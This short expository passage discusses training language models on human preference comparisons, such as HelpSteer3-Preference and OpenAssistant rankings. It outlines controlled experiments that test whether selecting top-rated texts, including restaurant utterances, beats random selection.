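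Preference datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference, by Wang and colleagues, use people's comparisons of responses as training data, rather than using ratings to decide which texts to keep. Developers typically train a reward model on these comparisons to predict which response people would prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Rejected responses remain useful as examples of what to avoid, so success with this method is not evidence that deleting low-rated texts from a dataset of demonstrations would help.

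Developers can test selection directly with OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations released in 2023 in which volunteers wrote and ranked alternative replies to the same prompt. They can train one model on the top-ranked reply to each prompt and another on a randomly chosen reply, so that both models see the same prompts and the same number of examples. If the replies also have similar lengths, and the first model is still better over several training runs, the human rankings are the likely reason.

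The equivalent test for restaurant utterances is to take several texts for each meaning representation, then train one model on the highest-rated text for each and another on a random one. To find out whether to discard the remaining texts, a developer can also train a third model on all of them.
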